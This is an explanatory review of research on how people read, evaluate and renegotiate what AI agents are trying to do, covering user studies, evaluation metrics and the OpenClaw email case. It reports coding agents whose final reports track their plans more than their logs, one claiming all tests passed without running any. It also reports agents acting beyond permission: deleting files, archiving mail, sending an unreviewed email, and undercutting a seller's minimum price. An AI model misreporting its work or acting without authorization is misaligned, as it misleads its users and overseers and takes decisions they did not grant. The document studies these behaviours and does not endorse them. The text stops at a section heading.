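# How people read and renegotiate the intentions of AI agents, and how to study it

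## What it means to read an AI agent's intentions, and why accuracy scores miss it

An AI agent is software that plans steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools such as a calendar, an email account or a web browser. Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program that learned to produce language from a great deal of text, so people can instruct them in ordinary sentences. Delegation means giving an agent a task and some discretion over how to do it. People who delegate seldom watch every step. They rely on a guess about what the agent is trying to do and revise it when the agent surprises them.

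An agent's intention here means the goal and plan that a person thinks it is pursuing. The person may be wrong, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. The usual ways of scoring AI systems miss these guesses because they compare what a system did with a correct answer and don't record what anyone expected or allowed it to do.

### One request and what it leaves open

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday example in which someone asks a personal assistant to organize a busy week. The assistant has access to the person's calendar, email and other services, and the schedule has to make room for work, family and some private life.

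The request leaves most of the decisions to the assistant. If the user turned down every evening call last month, that could reflect a standing preference or just a bad month. Moving a routine appointment is probably fine and cancelling an important meeting probably isn't, but the two may look the same on a calendar. To move anything that involves other people, the assistant has to write to them and decide how much to say about the user's reasons. Those people may exaggerate how busy they are to get a better slot. The assistant also has to decide when to check with the user, since asking about everything saves no work, but never asking means the user learns what it decided only afterwards.

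Each of these is an implicit decision, a choice the agent makes because the request left it open. Two people could type the same request and want opposite things.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a shortcut people use to predict the behavior of something whose workings they cannot inspect. They treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett called this the intentional stance and distinguished it from two others. In the physical stance, people predict from matter and physical law, as when they judge where a ball will land. In the design stance, they predict from what a thing is for, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring.

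A user who thinks "it won't move the school play, it knows that matters" is taking the intentional stance toward a calendar assistant. They seem to have no workable alternative, since nobody can predict a language model's next email from the physics of its chips, and the design stance helps little with a system whose designers meant it to handle almost any request.

On Dennett's view, the intentional stance is justified by how well it predicts behavior. It adds nothing for a thermostat, since saying "it wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts no more than knowing what thermostats do. The stance can also hide important details about how a system works. Someone who thinks of a mercury thermometer only as a thermometer will make bad predictions about it at 500 °C. Similarly, an AI assistant may keep the time of a school play free all month, then double-book it because a tool returned an incomplete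 calendar. Its user could not have predicted that from the assistant's goals.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that complex, goal-directed behavior in fluent language invites people to take the stance, but that even consistent behavior does not establish that what they attribute to the system is warranted. An older experiment suggests that people need little prompting to take it. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in between or had some deeper purpose. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) used this result to explain that people had credited DOCTOR, an early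 conversation program, with intelligence because they themselves had made sense of its replies. Researchers can measure how far people take the stance toward a particular system, as they have with AI companions.

### Mental models

The stance is a way of predicting. Users base their predictions on a mental model, a working idea of what the system can do, how it works and what it will do next. Mental models are usually incomplete, and a partly true one can mislead them badly.

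Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, describe how ChatGPT, when asked to chart a public dataset about leaves, charted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web at the time, but it did not fetch the real data because the command line where it ran its code had no internet access. A user who knew it could browse would still have wrongly expected it to chart the real data.

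People often build such models by informal trial and error, which covers only the cases they happen to try. This is harder with agents than with most software because the same request can lead to different steps on different days, partly because language models have randomness in their output and partly because the websites and files they work with change. Developers also update agents, so a person's model of an agent may be wrong after an update.

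### Common ground

A mental model belongs to one person, but conversation needs common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. People add to it by grounding, which means that speaker and listener work toward the mutual belief that the listener has understood to a standard "sufficient for current purposes".

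Grounding has two phases, in which one person presents an utterance and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded exchange that Clark and Brennan analyze, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers no. On their account, Alan had succeeded in asking his question only once Barbara had shown that she understood it, not when he finished his sentence. People seldom accept silence as enough and look for positive evidence, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a next turn that fits, or unbroken attention. They also try to limit their combined effort, so a speaker will often say a rough phrase and let the listener help repair it.

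This evidence is weaker when it comes from an agent. If a colleague replies "Sure, I'll organize your week," the fitting reply counts as a sign of understanding. It counts for much less from a language model, which can produce a fitting reply to almost anything. The rearranged calendar would show whether the agent understood, but by then the messages have gone out. The evidence needed also varies within a single task. Cancelling a meeting requires stronger evidence than archiving a newsletter, and one sentence of instruction may cover both.

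In November 2024, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI based a list of twelve communication challenges on this theory. They used "common ground" narrowly, to mean practical alignment about goals and the state of the world, and did not claim that agents understand things as people do.

| Direction | What the two sides need to get across |
|---|---|
| User to agent | The goal; the preferences to respect on the way; what to do differently next time |
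| Agent to user | What it can do; what it is about to do; what it is doing now; what side effects it caused; whether it reached the goal |
| Both, throughout | How the user can verify behavior; how to keep behavior consistent; how much detail to give; which past interactions to draw on |

The list came from the researchers' experience of building agents and from earlier literature, so it shows where trouble can arise but not how often. Two of their invented examples show how an agent can cause trouble by telling the user too little or too much. In the first, an agent clears space on a server by deleting old files without asking, including project documents the user had meant to review. In the second, an agent that manages social media accounts sends notices about everything, so the user overlooks an important one about a post the agent had moved to a sensitive date.

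### Shared cooperative activity

Working on a request together takes more than understanding it. Research on agents often cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of working together, which he called shared cooperative activity. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, explains it through two flatmates, John and Bob, who agree to clean their living room. Both are committed to getting the room clean. Each responds to what the other is doing, so John finishes dusting before Bob starts to vacuum. Each is ready to help the other, for instance by lifting the sofa.

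Their detailed plans must also mesh. Suppose John will use only environmentally friendly products, which someone has to go out and buy, and Bob intends to use the cheap ones under the sink. They share a goal but cannot clean the room together in Bratman's sense. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) adds that each person must intend the joint result to come about partly through the other's own intention. If one person plans to get the other to Boston in the trunk of a car, the two are not traveling there together in this sense.

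Meshing is probably the most useful part of this for thinking about agents. An assistant that frees up Friday by cancelling the user's physiotherapy is pursuing the goal it received, but its action clashes with a plan the user never mentioned. Much delegation also resembles what Bratman called prepackaged cooperation, in which people divide up the work and then do their parts without further contact. Bratman held that full cooperation also requires each side to keep responding to what the other does.

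The account fits agents imperfectly. Bratman was writing about small groups of equals and set aside activities in which some participants have authority over others, whereas a user can overrule an agent or switch it off. He also offered sufficient conditions for acting together but left open whether they are necessary, so an agent that fails to meet one might still count as a partner. Cila does not suggest that agents should copy human teamwork in every respect. The account still works as a guide to what can go wrong between a person and an agent, however those questions are answered.

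Bratman points out that people's plans for themselves are partial too. Someone who intends to visit a sister in Boston buys the plane ticket and decides later how to get there from the airport. A person who delegates does much the same, except that someone else fills in the rest.

### Why expectations change along the way

Bratman's planners fill in their plans as they go. Suchman gave plans a looser role in action. She compared a European navigator, who charts a course in advance and works to stay on it, with a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, who starts with a destination and steers by wind, waves, tide and stars. At any moment the Trukese navigator can point to where he is going, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all purposeful action is fundamentally like his, including action that follows a plan.

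She compares a plan to a map, which helps because the traveler can also look at the ground. A plan has to be vague before the action because nobody can foresee the circumstances. Afterward, people describe what they did as though they had followed the plan, and leave out the improvising. She studied a large photocopier with a computerized "expert" that guided its users. Its designers had built it on the idea that people's actions reflect an underlying plan. She attributed its limits to its insensitivity to users' particular circumstances. She argues that interaction succeeds when the parties can notice and repair differences in understanding, and that it doesn't depend on reliably recognizing intent.

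If that is right, a user cannot settle their expectations of an agent once, at the start. Users notice some preferences only when the agent violates them. For example, a user might see the week an agent has scheduled and only then realize how much they want a lunch break. Renegotiation means changing what an agent may do, or what one expects of it, after seeing it act.

Agents have made part of Suchman's argument testable, because they write down their plans, act, and then write down what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these texts with the automatic log of each agent's actions across 5,851 real sessions in which software developers used coding agents. To compare the sequences, they sorted plans, actions and reports into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Much as Suchman would have expected,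 agents commonly strayed from their plans, abandoning an average of 27.7% of the planned steps in the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan. How far an agent strayed was not associated with whether the developer later changed or removed its code (odds ratio 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.35).

The agents mentioned about one action in eleven in their final reports. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The more troubling problem is that the reports could lean toward what the agent had planned instead of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a report's sequence of actions appeared in the plan and subtracted how much of it appeared in the log. Reports tended to track the log when agents had kept to their plans, but resembled the plan more the further agents had strayed from it (a rank correlation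 of 0.55). A user who infers an agent's intentions from its report is therefore misled most in the sessions where the agent strayed furthest. One agent reported that all tests had passed, though its log shows searches through the test files and no test run.

All of this evidence comes from coding, and 83% of the sessions used a single agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. The comparison is also coarse because it sorts actions into only six types. The researchers do not infer any intent to mislead, and they cannot say whether the drift comes from training toward coherent stories or from summaries that rely on the plan.

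### What accuracy, precision and recall measure

Evaluations of AI systems mostly measure whether the output was right. Three metrics are standard for tasks with a yes-or-no answer. Accuracy is the share of all answers that were correct. Precision is the share of the system's yes answers that were correct. Recall is the share of actual yes cases that the system identified.

Take an agent that handles 1,000 emails, of which 200 should go to the archive.

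| | Should go to archive | Should stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent archived it | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Agent left it | 20 | 790 | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (180 + 790) / 1,000, or 97%. Precision is 180 / 190, or 94.7%, and recall is 180 / 200, or 90%. All three scores are good. One reason to report precision and recall as well as accuracy is that an agent that did nothing would still be 80% accurate.

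If the user had instead written "suggest which of these I could archive", all 190 actions would have been unauthorized, including the 180 that match what the user would have chosen. The scores would not change, because they only compare what the agent did with each message to the right answer and don't account for permission. The agent would have crossed an authorization boundary, the line between what a user has allowed and what the agent is technically able to do. The real inbox deletion involving the agent OpenClaw raised the same problem with much more at stake.

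Accuracy measures can account for permission by including it in the definition of a correct action, which drops precision from 94.7% to zero. This works when someone knows what the agent was permitted to do, but often nobody does. The user may never have thought about it before seeing the archive fill up, and then there is no right answer to score against. The corrected score also would not show whether the user noticed, what they thought the agent was doing, or whether they then restricted it, stopped using it or decided they liked the result.

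The three measures are still the right tools for work the user did authorize. They separate the ten messages the agent wrongly archived from the twenty it should have archived but didn't, and a user who fears losing an invoice will care far more about the ten. They also let us compare two agents fairly on the same mailbox and show whether an update made one worse.

Accuracy scores are also useful for checking a researcher's own instruments. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to extract planned steps from agents' prose. They checked the results by hand and found a precision of 0.81, which they judged good enough to build on. A second use of a model, to judge whether the log supported an agent's claims, failed the check. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% and a human coder accepted 36%. Their counts imply a recall of 81% but a precision of only 44%, meaning the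 model accepted most of the supported claims but also many unsupported ones. They drew no conclusions from that step.

Evaluation too often stops at measures of this kind. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) screened 138 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025, and kept 84 for *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*. Of these, 83% measured technical performance, such as task success or speed. Only 30% measured anything human-centered, which includes trust, usability and collaboration, and 15% measured both, so about two thirds measured technical performance and nothing about the people involved. Only 5% followed anything over time, which a study of renegotiation would need to do.

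Those percentages are rough. The reviewers coded each category as present or absent, so one question about satisfaction could count as much as a month of observation. Their separate figures for academic and industry papers are also inconsistent with the totals, since human-centered measures appear in 34% of the academic papers and 57% of the industry ones, yet in 30% overall. The imbalance is large enough that a fair amount of such error would not erase it. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues call technical measures necessary but insufficient, and the human-centered measures they want include the accuracy of users' mental models.

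### Five challenges from multi-agent research

The busy week example comes from a 2026 report by Mirsky and colleagues, members of the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems community, which studies how software agents interact with one another and with people. They use the example to set out five challenges that a success score does not measure.

An agent has to infer what its user wants, keep track of what supports each inference, and notice when one is out of date. Language models have done well on tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, but the results vary with the wording of the task and do not show that a model can maintain a consistent picture of someone over weeks. An agent also needs to know what it has the authority to decide, and users tend to state the result they want far more clearly than who may decide what along the way. Constant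 requests for approval wear people down, and passing a decision back to the user does not help if the user lacks the time or context to make it.

The third challenge is disagreement and explanation. A dispute over a fact calls for checking the fact, while a conflict between two people's interests may call for negotiation. A fluent explanation can persuade someone without identifying the basis for the recommendation. The fourth challenge is strategic influence and deception. An assistant can steer a user by choosing what to mention, even if everything it mentions is true, and the other people in the calendar can do the same to the assistant.

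The report is partly a case for its authors' own field. It contains no new experiment. Its proposed remedies, such as explicit models of the user's goals and formal rules for handing over control, come largely from that field's past work, but its diagnosis does not depend on them.

The fifth challenge is learning in both directions. When a user corrects an agent, the correction might concern one action, a mistaken goal, a general preference or the limits of what the agent may do, and an agent that confuses these will learn the wrong lesson. The user also learns when to rely on the agent and when to step in. Mirsky and colleagues warn that immediate success at a task can conceal lasting misconceptions. For example, someone whose week turned out well may not know why the agent moved what it did, and may find out only when it organizes a different week.

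## What people expect before and during their first use of an agent

Someone trying an agent for the first time has no earlier sessions to build a mental model on. They have the advertising, perhaps a demonstration video, and whatever they learned from chatbots. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared what companies promise with what 31 newcomers met when they tried two commercial agents. ("Johnny" is an old name in usability research for the ordinary, non-technical user.)

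### What companies promise

The researchers used online directories and web searches to collect 102 consumer products that companies marketed as AI agents, leaving out tools for programmers and other specialists. They recorded what the marketing claimed and did not test whether a product worked or was an agent in any strict sense, so the collection includes Netflix.

The marketing claims fell into three groups. Orchestration means operating other software for the user, creation means producing something such as a slide deck or a website, and insight means finding, analyzing or recommending things. A product could belong to all three. Of the 102 products, 98 offered to find information, 36 to automate work and only 18 to operate software directly, so a person who knew agents only from this marketing could reasonably have expected a better search engine.

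### Two agents and three tasks

Shome and colleagues then chose one task for each group, after checking that an agent could do it. Participants planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a ten-minute talk on a subject they liked, or drew up a budget for a $2,000 personal development allowance. Each person did two tasks in an hour-long video call, with 20 minutes for each. They used Operator, which OpenAI has since merged into ChatGPT Agent, or Manus, a general-purpose agent. Both agents could operate a browser on a remote computer while the user watched, and had a "Take Over" button that gave the user control of that computer. All the participants were in the United States and most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

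Participants thought aloud as they worked. The interviewer occasionally asked what they believed was happening, what they expected next and how well they thought the agent was doing. Unlike a success score, these answers record what users guessed before they saw the result.

The comparison between what the advertisements promised and what participants experienced is looser than it sounds. Participants did not read the advertisements, and the session script has no question about their expectations before they began. The script described each agent as similar to ChatGPT, which may have led people to expect a chatbot. The holiday and the allowance were imaginary, and the holiday task required an itinerary, not a booking.

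Most participants completed their tasks reasonably well and liked the agents. Afterward they filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. In the table, p is the chance of a gap in scores at least as large as the one observed if the two agents were equally usable.

| Task | Operator, mean score | Manus, mean score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 | 0.043 |
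| Allowance budget | 84.2 | 71.2 | 0.184 |
| Slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | 0.012 |

Each mean is based on only 9 to 13 ratings, and some people did the same task with both agents, so the researchers treat the tests as descriptive. Only the difference for slides would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Manus produced richer slides, while Operator often stalled when it tried to use other companies' presentation websites.

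The scores are high given how much trouble the study goes on to describe. Novelty may have raised them, and the tasks were easy. People can also like a result even if they were confused while the agent was producing it. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for designing agents, similarly warns that an agent can complete its task and still fail to act as the user wanted along the way.

### What the agent was doing, and why

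Many participants did not know how much to put in their first prompt or what the agent might do once they sent it. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". Some people gave the agent only the first step, to keep control of it, but it treated that step as the whole task and they felt trapped. Others wrote long prompts to keep it on track. One man had assumed he would need to supply the source material for his slides, and was delighted when the agent did the research itself.

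The clearest misunderstanding also involved slides. Operator tried to make them in Google Slides, which required a login, so it repeatedly asked users to press Take Over, sign in and hand back control. Some users thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves, which was a sensible reading of a request to take over. One of them said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

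Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without giving an error message, and many users did not realize that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own mistakes. The intentional stance helps little here, because an agent that is working and an agent that is stuck can look the same. One participant watched an agent's stream of progress reports and wondered whether hiding them would make the agent faster.

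### Thought partner or tool for execution

Participants also wanted different things from an agent. Some saw it as a thought partner. One woman liked to do the groundwork herself and then use AI to confirm that she had understood it correctly and missed nothing. Others saw it as a tool for execution and were happy to let it propose an outline and build the whole deck. The agents mostly behaved like over-eager tools with both groups.

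The agents also guessed at what their users knew and wanted. A man who asked for slides about bats got photographs with almost no text. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," he said, and he felt he could not give a talk from them. Another participant trusted his agent less because it planned his trip without asking whether he wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool or the plaza. The bat slides could still have scored well for accuracy, since nothing suggests that the photographs were wrong.

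The split is not clean, because the woman who wanted a thought partner was also among those who preferred to see only the final output, and she found the running reports overwhelming. A person can evidently want a say in the thinking without wanting a commentary on the work. Each person did only two tasks, so we cannot tell from the study whether such preferences depend on the person or the task.

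Shome and colleagues group these problems into five barriers. Agents did not behave as users expected, assumed trust before earning it, suited only some styles of working together, made users read and explain too much, and judged their own progress badly. To measure these problems, they propose counting how often users have to intervene, how long users take to recover from an error, and how often an agent stalls without recognizing it. They would also test how easily users can edit a plan, undo a step, make a precise change to a draft, or hand over a password safely. These measures would improve on a success score, but counts alone would still miss the misunderstanding about Take Over, because a log would show that someone pressed the button but not what they thought it was for.

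*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) advises designers to brief users on an agent's purpose, abilities and limits before first use, and to allow a learning period before the agent acts. A briefing could have explained Take Over, but it would have helped less with the bat slides, where the agent, rather than the user, was mistaken.

The study had no comparison group that used a chatbot or worked by hand, so it cannot show which of these troubles are specific to agents. Shome and colleagues argue that agents make familiar troubles more serious. A chatbot user can fix a vague prompt with another turn, but an agent can work on it for a long time, and cause side effects, before the user sees the mistake. The number of stalls comes from two 2025 products and is probably a poor guide to current ones, but Shome and colleagues also claim more broadly that people will still have to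 delegate, supervise and recover from errors however good the models become.

### Agents that researchers script, play or invent

Researchers have to simulate an agent to learn what people would want from one that nobody has built, or to make an agent fail at a chosen moment, because studying products on sale allows neither.

In an early study from 2024, ten people at a US technology company read transcripts of an agent negotiating the sale of a used camera on its owner's behalf. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the machine, to study agents that operate websites. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sessions in full. *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (Wadinambiarachchi,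 Waycott and colleagues, 2025) used design fiction, which asks people to respond to a technology that exists only in a story.

| Study | What was real | What was simulated | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sale | Dialogue that language models produced in more than 30 trial negotiations | The sale, the buyer and the participant's role as owner | Read six failed negotiations and commented aloud |
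| Cheng and colleagues | The Airbnb and Apple websites, and the commands participants typed | The agent and its mistakes | Gave it tasks, watched it work, interrupted it if they wished and commented aloud |
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | Participants' experience of design work | The agent, its software, the client and the project | Answered questions on story cards, criticized the researchers' answers and completed a worksheet |

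### Selling a camera

The camera study gave a buyer's agent and a seller's agent rules about price and shipping, let them bargain, and looked for failures that recurred. In one, the seller's agent bargained badly but stayed within its limits. In others it accepted slightly less than the owner's minimum, agreed to a phone call that nobody had mentioned, or stopped replying once the buyer disclosed that it was an agent too. From the participants' comments the researchers drew six dimensions on which user and agent have to align:

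- Knowledge: what the agent needs to know before it starts, such as scratches on the camera or where the owner can meet a buyer.
- Autonomy and agency: which limits it must keep to, and what it may decide when a situation falls near or outside them.
- Operation and training: which strategy it should follow, for instance whether to lower the price gradually, and what skills it needs.
- Reputation: how its manner, speed and promises reflect on the owner.
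- Ethics: among other things, whether it should admit to being a bot.
- Engagement: when it should contact the owner, and with how much context.

People disagreed on almost every dimension. One participant found it unacceptable for the agent to go below the minimum price, while another was satisfied because bargaining is flexible. One wanted to be part of every conversation about selling a house but would let the agent handle most of a camera sale.

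All ten participants said they could not foresee the situations an agent might meet. They worked out many of their rules only after reading about an agent that had broken them. The researchers therefore suggested that the agent should propose likely situations and default limits for the owner to edit. Participants saw only failures, so the six dimensions may give too much weight to what people worry about when an agent performs badly.

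### A researcher behind the screen

Before staging their agent, the computer-use researchers reviewed nine existing agents and interviewed eight practitioners in design and AI. From this they developed 21 considerations for designers in four groups: the user's request, how the agent explains itself, the user's control over it, and the user's mental model and expectations. The last group includes what the agent can do, which applications and data it can reach, and what risks it brings.

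The researchers then told 20 Apple employees that they had built a basic browser agent, but a researcher in another room was controlling the mouse. Ten participants used the agent on Airbnb and ten on Apple's store, and the researchers had planned problems for both sites. On Airbnb, a search for "Springfield" matched several towns, and the agent got stuck in a loop looking for waterfront homes under $500 a night and chose the wrong dates for a stay. On Apple's site, it picked the wrong warranty and opened a chat with customer service. Participants learned at the end that a person had been controlling the agent.

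When a request was ambiguous, some participants wanted the agent to make a reasonable guess, at least where a wrong guess would do little harm. Others wanted it to ask. One pointed out that if the agent chose between two products with similar names without saying so, the user might never learn that the other existed. Participants also said that how much initiative they wanted depended on their goal. They expected to hand off a specific errand and hear back at the end, but when exploring they wanted suggestions and a collaborator. This suggests that the split between partner and tool that Shome and colleagues found depends at least partly on the task.

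Cheng and colleagues report that participants wanted the agent's actions to be visible on screen at all times. Yet they generally said they would not watch closely in real life, because an agent they had to watch would save them no time. Visibility could still correct a user's mental model of what the agent had done. One participant noted that seeing the agent scroll would reveal that it had looked at only six rentals, which a list of results would not reveal.

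The researchers sorted 612 remarks from these sessions into their 21 considerations and needed no new ones. This is weak support for the list, because the person sorting the remarks started from it. Three of the remarks were about safety, one of the 21 considerations.

Having a person play the agent gives a researcher control over what the agent does, but it can also make the agent unrealistically capable. In another Wizard of Oz study, *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the person playing the agent typed messages that software read aloud over a video call while participants worked in real engineering software. This person had engineering experience and some freedom in how to play the part, and participants in such a study may be responding to human judgment that no agent on sale could match.

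### A story with flaps

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used no working agent and instead wrote a story about a small team designing a hiking app on I-space, a fictional platform with an agent called Idy. They divided the story among 21 cards. Each card had part of the story on the front, and many had a question on the back, such as what Idy could do to help. On some cards, a flap hid the researchers' own answer. Participants gave their answer first, then lifted the flap and criticized the researchers' answer. Sessions lasted 54 minutes on average.

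The ten participants imagined agents that would coordinate a team, look after its files, keep designers on track, challenge their ideas and suggest new ones. They wanted people to keep making the creative decisions, and most did not want clients to have the same access to the agent as designers. One suggested that an agent sorting a designer's archive might put a few things in the wrong place on purpose, because odd combinations can spark ideas. Each misplaced item would count as an error in an accuracy score, and participants testing an existing product would have been unlikely to bring up the idea.

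The researchers exaggerated to provoke reactions. On card 20, for example, Idy locks its users out of the platform for a day to give them distance from their ideas. Participants said an agent's freedom should depend on the stage of the work and how much is at stake. One welcomed unexpected suggestions while playing with ideas, but not when she was carrying out a plan under pressure.

The flaps protect the first answer on each card, but a participant who has read several of the researchers' solutions may start to think along the same lines. The sample was also less typical of working designers than "professional designers" suggests, since seven of the ten participants had researcher job titles.

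### Whether people would do what they say

People may not treat a real agent as they say they would treat an imagined one. In the Wizard of Oz sessions, many participants pressed the interrupt button, particularly when the staged agent made mistakes or went in circles. But when Operator, a real agent, stalled, many users did not notice. The groups differed, since the Wizard of Oz participants were Apple employees who already knew something about agents, and they could see the agent's mouse going in circles, whereas Operator froze. Even so, people who sincerely say they would stop an agent if it went wrong may not recognize when it does.

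Other answers were predictions that the session could not test. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study expected people to let an agent pay for a pizza after it had worked a few times, but to hesitate over larger sums. This is plausible, but participants encountered the agent in only one session, so they could not build up such a history. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that participants, as employees of the same company, may have given answers they thought the researchers would like.

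Simulation can also hide how much each preference matters. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes from people comparing 12 working agents. Correctness influenced their preferences most, and interaction and self-correction also contributed. A Wizard of Oz study can hardly show this, because the researcher decides how often the agent is right. Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to focus on the interaction instead of the agent's performance, so their 21 considerations show what people care about, but not how much of it they would give up for a more accurate agent.

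The objection applies less to the range of preferences these studies found. Users of real agents disagreed about many of the same things as people responding to simulated ones, including how much progress an agent should report, when it should ask and how much initiative it should take. Simulated agents therefore seem useful for learning what different people want, but not for predicting what they will notice or do. This conclusion relies on comparing different groups of people, since none of these studies followed the same person from an imagined agent to a real one.

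Designers can reply that waiting for real behavior has its own drawback. By the time an agent has regular users, its makers have already settled how often it asks and what it shows, and users have formed habits around those choices, so their preferences are partly a product of the design. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call their method a "tool for thinking" about the future, and they urge vendors to consider whether a design task needs automating at all. Liang and colleagues turned their 21 considerations into AgentUXlab, a public prototyping tool that lets a designer diagram when an agent should show a plan, ask a question or seek confirmation, and then try the result on a live website. Revising the design at this stage is much easier than changing it after thousands of customers have come to expect certain behavior.

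This is a good reason to ask people early, but it does not make their answers forecasts. Cheng and colleagues decline to use their sessions to recommend particular designs, and suggest that others test the findings as hypotheses in controlled experiments. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues likewise leave it to future studies to test whether their participants' ideas would work.

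## When an agent acts without permission: OpenClaw in a laboratory and in a real inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages. Unlike an agent in a story or a staged session, it can do real things its user did not want. In 2026, it acted before its user had given approval in both a small laboratory study and a widely discussed accident.

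### Five tasks for 20 students

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. They knew they were working on a laboratory machine with invented documents and a test email account. When asked beforehand what worried them, 15 named security and unintended actions, and 13 named accuracy.

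The researchers chose tasks that differed in how much private information they exposed, how much an error would matter, and whether the user could undo the result.

| Task | Privacy exposure | Stakes | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents | Low | Low | Yes |
| Draft and send an email asking a professor for clarification | Moderate | Moderate | No |
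| Compare three internship offers and recommend one | Low | Moderate | Yes |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes |
| Identify the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | Moderate | High | No |

After each task, the students answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated how well the agent had succeeded, how much they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, and how useful it was. They also said whether they had understood what it would do before it acted (transparency), whether they wanted it to ask before acting, and whether they wanted to check the result by hand. In addition, they wrote down the most confusing or risky part of the task.

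| Mean rating | Deadline | Email | Internships | Schedule | Submission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Supervision needed | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| Transparency | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Wish for approval | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
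| Wish to verify | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |

For the email, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65, compared with at most 2.85 for any other task. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the email differed significantly from all four other tasks on approval, and from all but the schedule on trust. Supervision, transparency and the wish to verify did not differ significantly between tasks.

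The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it first. All 20 students mentioned this in their written comments, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. At the end of the session, 15 asked for better previews before actions and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Eighteen thought OpenClaw was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, though 14 also thought it was more capable, and none ruled out using it again.

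### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it acted competently, but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. One student wrote that sending without a check might be risky, but also that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

Delegation regret differs from two more familiar problems, output errors and automation surprise. An output error is a wrong or poor result. Automation surprise is a term from aviation research, where Sarter and Woods described pilots confused by cockpit automation that acted correctly but unexpectedly. The email examples in the table are invented, and Pochampally and colleagues suggest the remedies.

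| | What troubles the user | Example with the email | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output error | The result is wrong | It asks the professor about the wrong project | Better output, and signs of how reliable it is |
| Automation surprise | The user can't tell what the system did, or why | The student finds a sent message and cannot explain it | A clearer account of past actions |
| Delegation regret | The system acted without approval | The email is good, but the student wanted to read it first | Previews, confirmation and control over when the agent may act |

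An accuracy score covers only the output error. The other two categories, delegation regret and automation surprise, are harder to separate in the data than in the table. In the schedule task, 8 of the 20 students were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a file to their directory. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. Pochampally and colleagues count this as delegation regret, but the reaction of a student who learned about the file only later seems closer to automation surprise.

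The study also did not measure regret directly. The researchers identified it from comments that combined praise for the result with discomfort about the action. Two coders agreed on 91% of codes, so the pattern is a credible description of what students wrote, but it doesn't show how strongly they felt. The written question asked for the most confusing or risky aspect of the task, so even satisfied students had to name a fault. Students could also want an agent to ask for approval without regretting the email it had just sent.

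The word "unauthorized" is also hard to apply here. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it. The student still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions", because they might have changed the content after reviewing it. Taken literally, the instruction gave the agent permission. But the student seems to have meant something like "send it once I'm happy with it" and to have noticed the condition only when the agent skipped it. Whether to wait for a review is an implicit decision of the kind the busy-week request leaves open.

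### Whether irreversibility and visibility explain the reaction

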